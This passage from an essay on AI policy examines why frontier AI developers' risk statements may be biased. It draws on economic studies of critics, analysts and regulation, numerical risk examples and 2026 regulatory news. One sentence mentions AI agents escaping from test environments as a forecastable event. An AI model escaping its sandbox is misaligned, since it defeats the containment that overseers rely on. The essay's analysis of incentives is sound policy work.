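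Film reviewers are harder to study because nobody can observe a film's true quality. *Structural Estimation of Expert Strategic Bias* (Camara and Dupuis, 2014) addresses this problem using 30,531 reviews of 2,413 films by 35 critics. Its model assumes that critics want to look competent. When expectations for a film are evenly balanced, a critic has no reason to hide an honest reaction, so reviews of those films reveal how good each critic's judgement is. The paper then estimates what honest reviews would have looked like for films with high or low expectations, and treats the difference from the real reviews as bias.

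Critics who liked a film panned it 8% to 11% of the time when expectations were low, and those who disliked a film praised it 13% to 15% of the time when expectations were high. When a critic's employer and the film's producer belonged to the same media group, the conflict of interest led critics who disliked the film to praise it about 5% of the time, though that estimate was less certain. Wanting to look competent seems to have distorted reviews more than the employer's interests did. AI developers may likewise adjust their statements towards what other experts believe.

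Most of the data behind these studies has no good equivalent in AI.

| What the economists had | What exists for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Thousands of judgements on a common scale | Far fewer safety reports and interviews, most without a probability |
| For the analysts, actual results within about a year | No catastrophe to compare with the predictions |
| Several experts judging the same company or film | Developers that mostly test only their own models |
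| Cases where experts had little reason to mislead, or where their incentives changed for unrelated reasons | Few clear examples |

A run of safe releases would not make up for this. Suppose a developer says that each release has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, when the true chance is 3%. The chance of 20 releases without an incident is 82% at the developer's figure and 54% at the true one, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the developer is right. Over 100 releases, the chances fall to 37% and 5%, which makes a clean record stronger evidence, but that many releases would take a long time. Developers could instead forecast more common events, such as how often agents will escape from test environments in the next quarter. Outsiders could check those forecasts within months if someone independent counted the events.

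Several embedded evaluators could judge the same company. If they behave like stock analysts, adding a second or third evaluator would reduce bias much more than adding a tenth.

### Why regulators can't simply ask

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why developers may give unreliable answers if a regulator asks how much harm they expect. In its model, one developer sells licences for an AI system to many households, and every licence does some harm to everybody, including the developer.

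Suppose a developer can sell a licence that is worth 100 to whoever buys it, but the sale does harm h to the developer and to each of 99 households. The total harm is 100h, so the sale benefits society on balance only if h is below 1. The developer can charge the buyer 100 and counts only the harm to itself, so it would sell the licence even if h were 99.

The standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Like the fines discussed earlier, a tax paid only after damage occurs does too little to deter a developer that is optimistic about the risk.

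A tax collected in advance can correct this, but it has to include a surcharge for the developer's optimism. If the public expects h to be 0.9 and the developer expects 0.1, the right tax in the model is 89.1 for the harm to households plus 0.8 for the difference in expectations. The developer then has a reason to claim falsely that it expects 0.9, because doing so would avoid the surcharge.

A developer shades its answer according to how it expects the listener to respond. In the cheap-talk model, it understates the danger because the public would respond with caution, whereas here it overstates the danger to avoid the tax on optimists. No government taxes optimism today, so understatement is probably the bigger problem, but an alarming answer could also be dishonest.

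Under the economists' preferred policy, the regulator decides how many people may use the system in a trial, looks at the results, and then approves the system or withdraws it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because in the model the policy works equally well without that knowledge.

It would work less well for frontier AI. The model assumes that everyone sees the trial results and that the regulator can undo a release, but developers control most test results and nobody can recall an open-weight model. An approval process also comes after the developer has chosen what to build. The working-paper version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that developers may then choose more novel and riskier designs than society would want.

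The model also includes only one developer. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Callander and Li in which more competition makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information, because established companies lose something if a bad innovation replaces what they already sell, while newcomers push for approval whenever they would benefit from it. Competition made stock analysts more honest, but analysts judge other people's companies, whereas developers seek approval for their own products.

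### Adding up the example

The running example roughly shows how the sources of the gap combine. The developer's prize is 4, and the rival, where there is one, is certain to release a system with a 10% risk. In the last two rows, the developer also puts about half as much weight on the loss from catastrophe.

| Case | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|
| The public, with no rival | 1% |
| Private prize alone | 4.8% |
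| Rival alone | 10% |
| Prize and rival | 13.5% |
| Prize, rival and half the weight on the loss (L = 49) | 16.7% |
| The same developer when a law stops the rival | 9.3% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

The three factors raise the limit more together than they do separately. Taken one at a time, the prize adds 3.8 percentage points to the public's limit, the rival adds 9 and the lower weight on the loss adds 1. That would give a limit of 14.8%, but the actual figure is 16.7%, because the prize matters more to a developer that cares less about the loss. Each factor's contribution also depends on the order in which they are added. Halving the weight on the loss adds 1 point on its own but 3.2 points if the prize and the rival are already included. The share of the gap that comes from profit therefore has no single value.

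The gap also depends on what the public can do. If the public can't stop the rival either, its limit rises to 10%, and the developer's limit of 16.7% is 6.7 points higher. A law that stops the rival lowers the developer's limit to 9.3% and the public's to 1%, a gap of 8.3 points. Such a law would make everyone safer, but it would also make this developer's advice less reliable.

The next table starts from the developer with a prize and a rival, whose limit is 13.5%, and changes one input at a time.

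| Input | Starting value | Limit if halved | Limit if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's risk (q) | 10% | 8.7% | 23.1% |
| Chance that the rival goes ahead (r) | 100% | 9.1% | Impossible |
| Private prize (W) | 4 | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Loss from catastrophe (L) | 99 | 16.6% | 11.8% |

The rival's risk matters most, though developers can judge it only from outside. The chance that the rival goes ahead matters a lot only if the rival is dangerous. Increasing that chance from zero to 100% raises the developer's limit from 4.8% to 23.1% if the rival's risk is 20%, but only to 5.8% if the rival's risk is 2%.

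Other plausible inputs give very different results, so any precise figure for the gap mostly reflects the assumptions of the person quoting it. The limit is about 3% for a developer with a prize of 1 that faces a 30% chance of a rival releasing a system with a 5% risk. It is about 30% for a developer with a prize of 7 (roughly the figure for an Anthropic founder) that gives the loss half the usual weight and faces a rival certain to release a system with a 20% risk.

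### What the evidence supports for each source

The evidence says more about the direction of each source than about its size.

| Source | Likely direction | Evidence | Differences between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prize | More risk | Good on the money and control at stake, poor on how far they sway decisions | Large, since ownership, control and other businesses differ |
| Fear of a worse rival | More risk, though the public would accept some of it if it couldn't stop the rival | Good that developers reason this way, poor on whether they are right | All can make the argument, but they can't all be the careful one |
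| Tolerance for risk | Unclear | Poor, because leaders give odds but not limits | Their odds differ, and their limits are unknown |
| Weight on the future | Could go either way | Very poor | Unknown |
| Commercial deadlines | More risk near a launch | Fair, with reports of shortened tests but also of safety delays | Large, and they change from month to month |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a pattern of misaligned incentives and concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, but it doesn't estimate how wide the gap is. It compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is also the most exposed to failures and depends on engineers, manufacturers and regulators to prevent them. In those industries, mandatory standards and liability help to bridge the gap.

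Developers also respond differently to the same proposed rule. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The proposal resembles what Anthropic asked Congress for in June 2026. Greater caution could explain Anthropic's position, but so could lower compliance costs, since it already works with outside evaluators.

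### When a developer is the more cautious side

A company can also be too careful. A developer that kept only a fifth of the gain from a product but had to pay for all the damage would accept a risk of 0.2/99.2, or about 0.2%, while the public would accept 1%. The developer might withhold a product that most people would want. Such excess caution is most likely when courts can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford the damages, as with bad medical advice from a chatbot. Founders who care a lot about future generations may also be more cautious than voters.

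In 2026, whether developers were more cautious than the American government varied from month to month. In May, the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government review of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with selected users. The plan would have let the government block any model it found unacceptably risky. According to 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, citing press reports, say the government made the scheme voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The government later cut the testing window from 90 days to 30, reportedly after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk complained to President Trump.

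Anthropic asked for a power to block dangerous models that June, so it may have disliked the May draft's design rather than its principle. Late that month the White House was still pushing to limit the latest models, and *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes swift opposition. Executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called the ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to Politico reporting cited in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

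By September, AI companies and the government had switched positions on regulation. The heads of AI companies were asking for it, while PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump's approach as "all gas, no brakes". Even a company that is more cautious than the White House can be less cautious than voters, most of whom want slower development and independent standards.

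### Statements that go against the speaker's interest

A developer's assurance that a system is safe enough should reassure the public more about some systems than others. Suppose nine in ten new systems are harmless and the risks of the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If a developer that accepts risks of up to 13.5% approves a system, the average risk is about 0.1%, well within the public's limit. But if outsiders already know that the system is one of the risky tenth, for instance because it has dangerous new abilities, the average risk after approval is 6.7%.

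Bad news from someone who would rather give good news deserves more weight. Blanes i Vidal found that when analysts forecast earnings 10 cents a share above the consensus, actual earnings were only 2 cents above it on average. When they forecast 10 cents below, earnings were 13 cents below. Investors seemed to know this. The good news raised the share price by 0.15% that day, while the bad news lowered it by 0.7%. Good news from analysts who had usually been too optimistic didn't raise the price at all.

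Similar arithmetic applies to a developer. Suppose one in ten of its systems is dangerous, and it warns the public about 60% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones, and calls the rest safe. A system it warns about then has a 40% chance of being dangerous, up from 10%, while a system it calls safe still has about a 5% chance.

Developers' statements deserve extra weight when they go against the company's interests, as when OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks, or when a senior Anthropic researcher admitted that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. Claims that safeguards are adequate, that rivals are less careful or that nobody could stop the technology make it easier for a developer to carry on. They may be true, but they need independent support.

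A warning is much weaker evidence of danger if it also benefits the speaker. If alarming statements attract investors or recruits, the developer in the example might issue warnings for 40% of its safe systems. A warning would then raise the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to 14%. Senator Bernie Moreno saw a contradiction in Anthropic inviting Americans to share in its growth while warning that AI might end humanity, and told Amodei to stop being alarmist. The invitation and the warning are consistent if warnings work as marketing, as some people suspected Hubinger's estimate did.

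Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard such warnings are to interpret. Mills reports that its risk section is 69,800 words long, while Meta's is 15,600. But the section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is 50,400 words, so length is weak evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Mills calls Anthropic's warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings, whereas Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. A warning that protects a company from lawsuits can be startling and still understate what its staff believe.

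A company that asks for regulation may get to shape the rules, so asking may also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a draft bill needn't contain everything its author wants, but says the terms were bad even as a compromise. Before the leak, the public had only Anthropic's description of the law it wanted.
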